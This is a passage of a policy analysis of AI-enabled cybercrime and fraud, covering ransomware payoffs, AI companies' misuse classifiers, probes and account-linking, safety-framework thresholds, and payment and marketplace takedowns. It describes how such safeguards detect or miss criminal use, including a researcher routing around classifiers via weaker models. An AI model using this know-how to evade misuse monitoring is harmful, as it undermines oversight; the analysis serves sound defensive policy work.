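Other evidence suggests that attack skill can raise the payoff too. Sophos found that 48% of victims whose data was encrypted in the attack paid the ransom, close to the four-year average of about 50%. Encryption stops a business from working, which gives it an urgent reason to pay. Most of the decline in payments may therefore come from gangs that only steal data. Encrypting a whole network usually requires control over much of it, which takes more skill or a more capable AI agent. The share of attacks that got as far as encryption rose from 50% to 56% in Sophos's survey.

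Attackers can also make good money from a single flaw. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes how the ransomware group Akira exploited one vulnerability to carry out a record number of attacks in July and August 2025. Akira demanded fairly small sums from medium-sized companies, and more of them paid than usual. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra break-ins are worth little.

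In the second quarter of 2026, the average ransom payment among Coveware's clients rose by 176% to about $1.88 million, while the median halved to $150,000. Much of the difference came from Silent Ransom, a gang that stole confidential files from prominent law firms. Its members phoned staff, pretending to be IT support, and some walked into offices. Better deception and a good choice of victims, both parts of the attack, increased the payoff, although Coveware does not link them to AI.

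Anthropic's remark is therefore fair for bulk data theft but doubtful for attacks that stop a business or expose unusually sensitive files.

### Harm without a payment

At $1.7 million each, 3,000 additional ransomware victims would spend about $5 billion on recovery even if none paid a ransom. If AI increased the number of attacks by half, it would do a great deal of damage even if gangs earned no more money.

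Some attackers do not want money. The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's report took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. With Claude's help, the activist then built a search engine that combined stolen material with tens of millions of rows of older leaked data, and published it on the dark web so that anyone could look up people linked to a political movement. Payment systems could not have stopped this. But the search engine was supporting software, so AI help with infrastructure also made the stolen data more harmful.

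Spying is similar, and hardly any of its cost is counted in the $500 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues leave out stolen intellectual property and damage to national security because they are so hard to price, so the drone software taken by the suspected Russian group that Anthropic described would add almost nothing to the total. They leave out the distress of fraud victims and the suffering of trafficked scam workers for the same reason. These omissions understate the harm from both kinds of crime, and there is no good way to tell which is understated more.

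Extortion needs much less infrastructure than investment fraud. A gang that steals a company's files needs a way to send messages, somewhere to publish the files and a cryptocurrency wallet. An investment scam may need hundreds of chat workers, fake websites and a supply of bank accounts. AI that can carry out an intrusion can therefore do most of the work of extortion, whereas AI that can write convincing lies does much less of the work of an investment scam.

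### Ordinary years and very bad ones

An average can hide the harm from rare disasters. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that the WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion of damage in 2017 and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both could have done far more damage, but an accidental off switch halted WannaCry after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. The study estimates that worst-case versions would each have caused around $100 billion of damage.

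The two worms also provide unusually direct evidence of what had been holding attackers back. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. The makers of both worms used them within two months, so they evidently had the other skills already.

In the study's model, expected damage would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year if AI enabled many more hackers to write such exploits. A 0.2% to 2% rise in all cybercrime would do the same amount of damage. By this measure, AI that made ordinary fraud slightly more productive could easily do as much harm as AI that made catastrophic worms possible.

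There are two reasons to give the worms more weight. First, the estimate may be out of date, because it rests partly on a survey of 17 to 21 people in each round that finished before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared. The median expert expected AI to give hackers this ability in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, and the study now describes both dates as conservative. Second, $100 billion of damage in a few days is worse than the same amount spread over millions of small losses, because hospitals and ports could stop at the same time and there would not be enough specialists to repair everything.

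Lukosiute and colleagues point out that AI companies' safety frameworks usually focus on single large events, so a company's AI could contribute to an extra $100 billion of small frauds without any one case crossing the company's threshold.

In general, help with infrastructure is more likely to raise the volume of crime, and help with attacks is more likely to make the worst case more severe. But the autumn 2026 attacks that the NCSC described used ordinary techniques in large numbers, so help with attacks raised volume there. Help with infrastructure could also make the worst case more severe, because resellers of stolen AI access could supply someone trying to build a worm.

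### Risk models that stop at the break-in

AI companies usually assess criminal misuse by testing how well a model performs each stage of an intrusion. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, chose seven typical attack patterns, looked for the bottlenecks in each, and then wrote 50 tests for AI models.

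Their central idea is that AI is most dangerous where it makes a previously demanding stage of an attack easy. They judge how demanding a stage is by the time, effort and knowledge it requires, and by how easily an attacker can repeat it. These measures would apply equally well to recruiting mules or running a card shop. But their seven stages end when the attacker achieves the objective inside the victim's system, so their bottleneck analysis leaves out negotiation, the sale of data and laundering.

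*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) can better account for supporting work. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. If 100 attackers make 10 attempts each, 5% succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million, the yearly damage is $50 million. AI that doubles the success rate raises the damage to $100 million, and so does AI that handles the attackers' servers and paperwork so that they can make twice as many attempts. Tests of hacking skill would detect only the first effect. Researchers would have to estimate the second separately, perhaps from how attackers spend their working day.

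The damage figure may also need to change as attacks increase. A figure based on ransoms should fall when more victims refuse to pay, while one based on repair costs may stay the same or rise because repair specialists become scarce. A romance-baiting scam involves no intrusion, so it needs a separate scenario with its own stages.

Lukosiute and colleagues propose choosing a set of typical crimes, including both hacking and fraud, and weighting each by its share of total damage. For each crime, researchers would track signs that AI was changing it, such as AI-written code in malware or fewer jobs in scam operations. A standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would then judge whether the combined effect had passed a threshold, for example a 20% rise in damage. The result would still depend on judgement, but the panel could at least notice if AI were helping criminals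 move money more than it helped them break in.

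## Safeguards inside AI services

An AI company can act against a criminal customer by refusing a request, closing an account based on its activity over time, or limiting who may use a model. According to the fourth premise, safeguards should concentrate on infrastructure. For AI companies, that is good advice only if they can tell a criminal's supporting work from everyone else's, and a single request seldom contains enough information to do so.

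### Why an exploit stands out and a translation does not

Companies mostly check requests with classifiers, which are programs that read the user's request, the model's reply or both and estimate whether they are harmful. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes several designs. A company can give a language model written instructions to act as a classifier, or train a model on thousands of labelled examples. It can also use a probe, a much smaller program that looks for signs of harmful content in the main model's internal activity. If the classifier's score is high enough, the service blocks the reply.

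Refusing requests works best when the reply would be dangerous. Exploit code for a particular product does the same thing whoever runs it, and very few people ask for it. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer.

A classifier can often recognise a request for an exploit, but the purpose of the request is harder to judge because security staff also write exploits, for example to check that a patch works. The Frontier Model Forum says malicious intent is very difficult to detect in security work, and suggests also considering who is asking, what the target is and whether the help would remove a bottleneck for an attacker.

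The content of a translation request doesn't help identify scams. "Did you get home safely yesterday?" could come from a scam worker or from someone with a partner abroad. Requests to build a criminal shop also look ordinary, because such a shop needs product pages, a payment system and a refund form, as any shop does.

Some supporting work is easier to recognise as criminal. Few people have an honest reason to test thousands of other people's card numbers. The scam networks that OpenAI banned also used ChatGPT to record workers' fines and to estimate how much they could take from each victim, which no legitimate business does. But these clues came from the networks' wider use of their accounts, and the translations alone would probably have looked harmless.

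### A detector that is right 99% of the time

In a hypothetical example, an AI service has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 run scams. A detector reads everyone's conversations, catches 99% of the scammers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 990 scammers and 99,990 honest users, so only about 1% of the roughly 101,000 people flagged are scammers.

The detector has a low error rate, but honest users outnumber scammers by almost 10,000 to one. A company that banned everyone flagged would ban 101 honest people for each scammer. Having staff review each case for ten minutes instead would take about 16,800 hours, or more than nine years of one person's work. For scammers to make up half of those flagged, the detector would have to flag only about one honest user in 10,000.

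The honest people flagged would tend to be those whose conversations most resemble a scam, such as people courting someone in a foreign language, novelists, dating coaches and licensed investment advisers.

AI companies also have information that does not depend on what the user writes, such as the payment card, the device, the network address and links to other accounts. An honest person whose chats resemble a scammer's is not much more likely than anyone else to share a payment card with a banned account. The table shows how each of two extra pieces of evidence, used separately, would change the invented example.

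| Evidence | Scammers flagged | Honest users flagged | Share who are scammers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Conversations, plus use of a virtual private network (88% of scammers, 10% of honest users) | 871 | 9,999 | 8% |
| Conversations, plus a card or device linked to a banned account (60% of scammers, 0.1% of honest users) | 594 | 100 | 86% |

A link to a banned account adds strong evidence of scamming, while use of a virtual private network adds little because many honest people use one. One person could review the remaining 694 cases in about three weeks, but the company no longer looks at 396 scammers whom the detector had caught.

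The last row also assumes that honest users with suspicious conversations are no more likely than other honest users to share a card or device. This would be false for a call centre whose staff all chat with strangers from the same computers. If 1% of the flagged honest users shared a card or device, 1,000 of them would remain and the share of scammers would fall to 37%. That is accurate enough for choosing which users to review, but not for banning them automatically.

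Real cases suggest that links between accounts help detect misuse. The conversations in the dating-app network looked like ordinary role-play, but most of the accounts belonged to networks that resell access from China. Anthropic says it often disrupts such accounts through its general measures against account abuse. It also traced nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers developing software for attack drones. Eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work, so a detector that read each account's conversations separately would have found nothing to flag in those eight.

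The best evidence of fraud is usually a victim's payment, which an AI company does not see. It would need a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange to tell it that a customer had received stolen money.

Watching accounts over time also reduces honest users' privacy, because the company has to keep and examine records of what they do. The Frontier Model Forum says it is difficult to define abusive patterns accurately without invading privacy or flagging harmless research.

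### Checking who gets access

For exploits, a company can reduce false alarms by asking honest users to identify themselves. Suppose 1,000 of a service's 10 million users want exploits for crime, 20,000 want them for security work, and a classifier recognises all their requests. Fewer than 5% of the users it flags are criminals. The company then blocks this kind of help by default but offers it to anyone who can prove that they work in security. If 18,000 of the professionals do so, the company still blocks 3,000 people, a third of them criminals. Almost none of the other users notice the safeguard.

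Checking users' professions would not work for translation, because the millions of people who ask for it have no profession in common. A company would have to verify almost everyone to inconvenience 1,000 scammers, and criminals already try to pass similar checks at banks.

The dating-app studio sent about 170,000 messages a day through Claude, far more than any individual could need. A narrower rule might reasonably require only customers who run chat services on that scale to say what their business is and who owns it. Most would be legitimate companies with customer service bots, and answering once would be a small burden for them.

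Anthropic came to a similar view about biology after finding that researchers had used Claude to redesign toxins, possibly for medicine. It concluded that a classifier cannot both allow useful work and prevent harm when nobody can reliably identify the user's intent, so it wants to offer its most advanced biological abilities only to trusted users. Work that supports crime raises the same problem of intent, but access controls suit it poorly because there is no small group of trusted users.

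### What companies do now

By June 2026 Anthropic had added safeguards to its most capable models that block some cyber requests as users make them, including requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. Guru and colleagues explain that security professionals can still use the models for riskier tasks common to attackers and defenders by going through a Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic also used their study of banned accounts to extend its detection classifiers and probes to the techniques most common among the riskiest accounts, and it is developing ways to recognise long chains of actions that an AI agent carries out on its own.

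The Frontier Model Forum says other companies are piloting access programmes for defenders. It warns that small organisations may lack the staff or money to meet strict requirements and could lose access to useful tools.

Companies ban accounts for fraud as well as for hacking. In the dating-app case, Anthropic banned the studio's many disposable accounts and those of its employees.

Sharing findings is particularly useful against supporting work, because one company may see only part of an operation. The company whose model made the dating-app studio's profile pictures, for example, would have seen only requests for portraits. Anthropic told the other providers what it had found, and gave Apple and Google details of how the apps had got through app store reviews. In another case, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics.

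None of these safeguards is complete, since some harmful requests get through and some banned users come back.

### Which harms have thresholds

Companies treat a few dangers more formally, by defining thresholds in their safety frameworks. These are usually levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards before release. Fraud is almost entirely missing from these frameworks.

| Company | Harms with thresholds | Is fraud included? |
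|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | No |
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control over AI | No |
| Google (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control and automated AI research | Not by name |
| Meta (January 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, and cyber risks, which include fraud and scams on a large scale | Yes |

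Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks either, although Anthropic blocks many cyber requests. The policy covers only the catastrophic risks the company prioritizes. Anthropic deals with other harms through its usage policy, and covers legal thresholds in separate documents. A company without a threshold for a harm may still guard against it, but it has not committed to strengthening its safeguards when its models reach a given level of ability.

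According to The Decoder, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This second framework covers the same four risks as the EU code: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI set the framework's levels itself. Judging by this document, a company can comply with the code without setting a threshold for fraud.

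OpenAI describes harmful manipulation in terms of influence operations, election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion. It has not set levels for this risk, and thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. Its definition of loss of control includes a model doing something that would be theft or extortion if a person did it. The framework could therefore cover an AI that stole money by itself, but probably not a person who used AI to run a romance scam.

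The size of the harm is another obstacle. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The network that Jingliang Su laundered money for took $36.9 million from 174 people. Even if OpenAI treated all 174 frauds as one incident, the losses would be less than 4% of the $1 billion threshold.

Google's definition of manipulation is broader. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has an exploratory threshold for models that can substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. A model that persuaded huge numbers of people to hand over their savings might qualify. But the threshold concerns the power to manipulate, and the stronger evidence from scam compounds is that AI saves labour. A model no more persuasive than a person could let each worker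 handle ten times as many victims and still be far below the threshold.

Meta's threshold fits fraud better because it is based on the resulting harm, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as widespread economic damage "via scaled long form fraud and scams". Microsoft mentions phishing and deception only at the second-lowest of its four levels, and only as help for unskilled attackers.

The companies could also use lower thresholds. Google has introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe, so far for weapons and misaligned AI, and says it may add others. A level for fraud would need a different test from the usual ones, such as how many conversations one worker can manage at once with the model, compared with the best tools available without it. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to count help that adds up across many people rather than enabling one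 large attack, and a company setting a threshold for fraud would have to decide that.

### The case for keeping the focus on attacks

AI companies have good reasons to give cyberattacks more attention than bookkeeping for criminals. Requests for help with attacks are easier to identify, and verified access can limit the burden on defenders. The worst attacks are also much more harmful, since one worm could do more damage in a week than many scam networks do in a year.

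Withholding the strongest models also matters more for attacks. The clearest evidence comes from biology, where a researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because classifiers blocked this work on stronger models, the researcher used only two of the weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that they provided mainly clerical help, much less than its more capable models would have given. The company was assessing its own safeguards, but weaker models are plausibly less useful for difficult research.

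Breaking into a well-defended network is similar, as the gap between OpenAI's Astra models and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy suggests, but an older model can translate a scammer's messages well. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August while Astra was still in development, that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. Models became good enough at translation and shop software gradually and some time ago, so there was no comparable moment for those tasks.

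Safeguards against helping with attacks can also be worthwhile even if they work for only a few months, because software makers can use the same models in that time to find and patch flaws. Delaying a scammer's access to better translation gives potential victims no similar chance to prepare.

### The case for doing more, and what open-weight models change

The opposing case starts from the size of fraud losses and the evidence that scam workers use AI every day. Those workers relied on ChatGPT even though free models were available, and forum members complained that safeguards on mainstream chatbots got in their way. So criminals prefer commercial services and are inconvenienced when they lose them. Companies can link accounts and close whole networks at once, so they can cause this inconvenience without recognising every harmful request.

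How far this argument holds depends on what criminals could use instead. Suppose a scam gang and an extortion team each choose between no AI, an open-weight model and the best commercial model.

| | No AI | Open-weight model | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam gang's monthly income | $100,000 | $125,000 | $130,000 |
| Extortion team's monthly break-ins | 2 | 4 | 10 |

A perfect safeguard on the commercial model would send both groups to the open-weight one. The gang would lose $5,000 of the $30,000 that AI had added to its income, or a sixth. The extortion team would lose six of its eight additional break-ins, or three quarters. If open-weight models caught up a few months later, the safeguard would stop preventing either group's gains, but it would have delayed the more dangerous gains.

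For now, the scam gang would probably lose more than this. Open-weight models are slower and harder to run, and managers in scam compounds distrusted the Chinese ones, which include many of the best. A supplier could remove these obstacles by renting out a ready-made service, so they may not last.

The available alternatives also affect how a company judges its own responsibility. Google says that releasing a model is less likely to add much risk if another public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. This reasoning is sensible for a single release, but applied to fraud it would excuse almost every company, because several models are already good enough for a scammer's supporting work. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging significant risks from its models even when it thinks they add little to the risk from other companies' models. An acknowledgement does not reduce the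 risk, but it would let outsiders see how much fraud the companies together make easier.

Bans also affect some kinds of supporting work much more than others. A consultant who probably worked for Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring the country's phone networks. The system ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account stopped further design work but not the surveillance. Similarly, a card shop keeps working after its owner loses access to the AI that wrote its software. But a chat operation needs the model for every message, so a ban interrupts it immediately, until the operator finds another model or account.

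## Controls on payments, marketplaces and communications

A card shop that loses its AI account still needs a way to take money, phone numbers for its accounts and somewhere to advertise. Banks, phone companies and messaging services control those things. If many criminals share a few suppliers, closing one supplier should prevent more crime than pursuing each fraud separately. This is the fourth premise applied to everyone other than AI companies. The best tests of this idea involve crimes in which generative AI played little or no part.

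### Cutting off card payments

After Levchenko and colleagues found that three banks handled payment for nearly all spam-advertised goods, Visa and brand owners began to put pressure on the sellers' banks. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules for banks that served online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeits, and raised its fines. A company whose brand a seller had copied could buy something from the seller and send the evidence to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and told it to deal with the problem or face penalties.

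McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 groups that sold medicines or pirated software through hired advertisers. Over about two years they attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and their card issuers told them which bank had taken each payment. Using complaint records they had obtained, they compared what happened after sellers stopped using 48 merchant accounts that had drawn complaints and 185 that had not.

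| Next order from the same seller | After a complaint | Without a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Went through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| No later order succeeded | 21% | 18% |

Nearly all the accounts that drew complaints disappeared within 30 days, but most sellers then found another bank. The difference between 21% and 18% is too small to show that complaints put sellers out of business. However, the comparison probably understates the effect, because some of the other 185 accounts may also have closed because a bank was worried.

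Changing banks was expensive. Banks that accepted risky merchants commonly held back 10% of the merchants' takings for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. If a hypothetical seller took $2 million a month and the bank held 10% for six months, the bank would be holding $1.2 million, and the seller could lose all of it when the account closed. The brand owner would have spent a few tens of dollars on a test purchase, plus some staff time.

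Complaints worked much better against pirated software. Of the 16 accounts that drew complaints, 6 led to no further successful orders. One large software maker pursued every group selling its products, then each new account they opened. In November 2011 a group called OEMPay told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Two groups kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products, but continued to pirate other companies' software.

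The medicine sellers had more money and more ways to get around the rules. About half of their payments in the last eight months of the study carried a false label, such as cosmetics or groceries, up from roughly a tenth at the start. Some sellers demanded identity documents from new customers to keep out investigators. One advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were going through after that, so the checks also drove away buyers. McCoy and colleagues' test orders end in mid-2012, so they don't show how long the damage lasted.

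### Closing attack-for-hire services

There is better evidence on how long the effects last for police action against booters, the services that knock websites offline for a fee. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used decoy machines, which booters tried to misuse, to count attacks. They estimated the expected number of attacks each week from the long-term trend and the season, then measured how far the actual number fell below it. In *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues used similar methods to study a larger operation that began in December 2022. The last column multiplies the size of each fall by its length.

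| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Attacks avoided, in weeks of normal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Police close Webstresser, a large booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | Up to 6 weeks | Up to 2.4 |
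| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | No clear fall | – | About 0 |

The longest-lasting effect followed the closure of a place on a forum where many criminals advertised. The closure came after an FBI agent telephoned the forum's owner, and it cost almost nothing. This is good evidence for targeting resources that many criminals share, although the closure prevented only about 7% of a year's attacks.

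Some of the falls attributed to police action in these estimates may have had other causes. Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks dropped well below the expected level and then matched them to known events, which makes coincidental matches more likely. Attacks also tend to dip around Christmas, when police often act. But differences between countries make coincidence a less likely explanation. After Webstresser closed, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but not significantly in Russia. In the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, attacks more than doubled, probably in revenge.

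Vu and colleagues helped run the page shown to visitors to the seized sites, so they could watch what customers did. Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 25 returned, half of those within 19 hours. They reopened under similar names but attracted 80–90% fewer visitors. The total number of attacks recovered anyway, presumably because customers found other services or methods. All 11 booters seized in May 2023 came back.

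The UK's National Crime Agency tried discouraging customers instead. From December 2017 to June 2018 it bought Google adverts telling people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing while the adverts ran, although attacks on American targets kept rising. Growth resumed after the campaign ended. The adverts probably worked because many young users believed that booters were legal, whereas scam compounds and ransomware gangs already know they are breaking the law.

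### What happened when Huione's marketplace closed

The closure of Huione's guarantee marketplace, where an operator held payments in escrow for scammers and launderers, was a much larger test. In early May 2025 FinCEN proposed barring US financial institutions from holding correspondent accounts for Huione Group. Foreign banks use these accounts to move dollars through the United States. FinCEN finalized the measure that October.

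Telegram did more immediate damage. The marketplace disappeared on 13 May 2025 after Telegram banned thousands of its channels and usernames, according to CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*, which draws on work by the blockchain analysis company Elliptic. Incoming payments fell to nearly zero. The marketplace's customers paid only in Tether, so a rule about dollar accounts at US banks could not have stopped those payments directly.

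Sellers moved almost at once to Tudou Guarantee, another Telegram marketplace. Its users more than doubled, and its incoming payments soon matched Huione's old volume. Huione had prepared by buying a 30% stake in Tudou five months before the ban. It had also launched its own digital currency, which it claimed nobody could freeze, as Lawfare reported.

Huione gained some business after the ban. TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* reports that transactions at Huione Pay, the group's payment company, rose by 50% and then settled about 10% above their earlier level. This is probably because Tudou's sellers used Huione Pay to receive and store their money. Telegram banned Xinbi, the other big marketplace, at the same time, but Xinbi quickly returned and its daily incoming payments rose by 90%. Security writer Bruce Schneier's *Telegram Hosting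 World’s Largest Darknet Market* quotes a WIRED article on Elliptic's later finding that Tudou and Xinbi together handled close to $2 billion a month, and that these markets were bigger than ever.

Criminologists call this displacement, meaning that offenders move to another place, method or supplier when one is blocked. Huione Pay did much the same after Cambodia's central bank revoked its licence in March 2025. By November, a company called H-Pay had put up its own signs at Huione Pay's headquarters and several branches. FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group, a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026) describes a Huione Pay hotline directing a journalist to H-Pay's app. Cambodia reportedly revoked H-Pay's licence too, in April 2026. FinCEN expected another replacement, and in June it proposed extending the US measure to H-Pay and any successor.

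An arrest, rather than a ban, ended the Tudou marketplace. On 6 January 2026, Cambodian authorities arrested Chen Zhi, the chairman of Prince Holding Group and an alleged scam tycoon linked to Tudou. The marketplace's activity collapsed the next day, according to American Banker's *$12 billion crypto scam market Tudou shuts down*. Three rivals each announced that they had taken Tudou over, but much of its trade went to Xinbi, according to *The Tudou Succession* by the security company Flare.

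The UK sanctioned Xinbi in March 2026, and the United States followed in September, also seizing its Telegram channels and $52.8 million from 52 digital wallets (Reddick, 2026, *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*). Xinbi had processed at least $24 billion since 2022, so the seized money was about 0.2% of the total. The seizure probably took a much larger share of the operators' own profits, because most of the $24 billion belonged to sellers and customers.

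### When displacement still costs criminals something

Sellers can move more easily when they can take their customers with them. Huione's sellers could take theirs because the buyers were already on Telegram and payments worked the same way everywhere. Booters that changed their web addresses lost most of their visitors. Earlier, when PayPal closed booter operators' accounts, only 11% of one service's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, although the service probably stayed profitable.

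Being forced to change suppliers also costs criminals more when the old supplier is holding their money. The medicine sellers risked losing their deposits with each bank. H-Pay suffered a run in December 2025, and there was a note for customers on the headquarters door about a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan". Guarantee marketplaces also depend on customers trusting them with money, so a run may damage them more than losing a channel does.

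The frequency of closures matters a great deal. Suppose a shop makes $10,000 a week in profit and each closure costs it $60,000 in lost sales, forfeited deposits and customers who never return. One closure a year would take about 12% of its profit, and one every six weeks would take all of it. The software maker's campaign came close to this, because sellers knew that it would pursue each new account. Huione's marketplace, Tudou and Xinbi each had months between disruptions, which gave sellers time to establish themselves elsewhere.

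The May 2023 seizures suggest that repetition alone is not enough. The booters that had survived the first round were more committed and had learned to expect another. Half were back online within two hours of registering a new address. Repeated closures are more likely to work when the lost resource takes weeks to replace, as a merchant account did.

### Duties on banks, phone companies and platforms

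Police and prosecutors can close only a few criminal services at a time, but laws can make the legitimate companies that fraudsters use responsible for detecting fraud every day.

Since October 2024, a UK rule has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. If a scammer persuades someone to transfer £9,000 to a money mule, the mule's bank loses £4,500, so it has a direct reason to refuse or close mule accounts. US Regulation E gives banks much less reason to do so, because it generally does not cover payments that customers make themselves.

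Early figures from the UK regulator showed that firms were returning most of the money the refund rule covered. This helps victims, but refunds do not show whether fewer people were defrauded. Fraud may move to payments outside the rule, such as transfers abroad, or cryptocurrency that victims buy in their own names and then send to a scammer. Some fraud would still be harder to commit, because fewer people know how to buy cryptocurrency than how to make a bank transfer. Banks that pay for every mistake may also delay legitimate payments or close honest customers' accounts.

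Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, requires banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams, with large fines for failure. In principle, this addresses a weakness of the UK rule, which makes banks pay for a fraud that may have begun with an advert on a social network. A phone company may also be better placed than a bank to notice an operation like the Latvian SIM-box service. The government is applying the framework one sector at a time, so results will take longer to appear than in the UK.

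The US measure against Huione is much narrower and takes little work to follow. FinCEN estimated that about 129 financial institutions would have to act on the extension to H-Pay, and that each would need about four hours, or 516 hours in all. The work is limited because the rule names a single group. Banks have to watch for Huione and its successors, but the rule does nothing about scammers who use another launderer.

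### Whether AI speeds up rebuilding or detection

AI seems unlikely to help booters return much faster after a takedown, because they were already coming back within hours. Their problem was losing visitors, which rebuilding a website with AI does not fix. Sellers who need a new bank have more to gain from AI-written company histories and invoices, but a bank still has to approve their applications.

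Marketplaces sell AI tools, but the high reported growth in vendors' income mainly shows that hardly anyone sold such tools in 2021. The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026) repeats a Chainalysis estimate that AI vendors' income grew by 1,900% a year from 2021 to 2024. Growth at that rate multiplies income by 20 each year, or by 8,000 over three years. All the scam technology vendors that Chainalysis tracked took $375.9 million in 2024. Even if AI vendors had earned all of it, their income in 2021 would have been about $47,000.

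Investigators could use AI in similar ways. McCoy and colleagues had to maintain a different name, phone number and address for each test buyer, and answer calls from suspicious shops. AI agents could do much of this, letting a brand owner or police force test hundreds of shops a week and complain about each new account as it appeared. Smaller companies could then afford the kind of persistent campaign that worked against pirated software, though investigators would still need card issuers to supply cards and trace the payments.

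Language models could also help track sellers who change names. Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group’s Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026) found that sellers on guarantee marketplaces increasingly buy Telegram usernames and anonymous phone numbers, and attach several usernames to one account to avoid detection. A model could compare thousands of adverts for repeated wording, prices and wallet addresses.

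However, better detection helps little when nobody acts on it. Elliptic easily found the markets that replaced Huione's, but its founder, Tom Robinson, told The Hacker News that Telegram had stopped taking action against such markets after closing Huione's. From then until the seizures of September 2026, the obstacle was Telegram's unwillingness to act.

Speed matters more for banks. The FBI team that froze 58% of the money in suspicious transfers could do so only because some of it had not yet moved on. If launderers use AI agents to forward payments within seconds, that share will fall unless banks use AI to stop payments before they leave. Banks have the advantage of seeing the payment first, but they must avoid blocking honest customers, while a launderer who makes a mistake loses only one payment.

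### Crimes that do not depend on these services

Payment controls do very little against spies and saboteurs, who have nothing to cash out. Moving police and security staff from computer defences to payment controls could therefore reduce fraud while leaving countries more exposed to sabotage.

State hackers who steal money are an exception, since North Korea's hackers relied on launderers such as Huione. Some other attackers also buy from criminals. The politically motivated hacker ran a campaign on stolen AI keys, and the NCSC saw attackers using illegal resellers in autumn 2026. Both depended on a trade that police could disrupt. Closing those resellers would hamper attackers who cannot get AI access any other way.

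Controls on payments, marketplaces and communications would make little difference to a well-funded group that can rent servers through a front company and run open-weight models on its own machines. The Changsha group looked for flaws in its own copies of security devices, so no bank, marketplace or phone company would have had any reason to notice.
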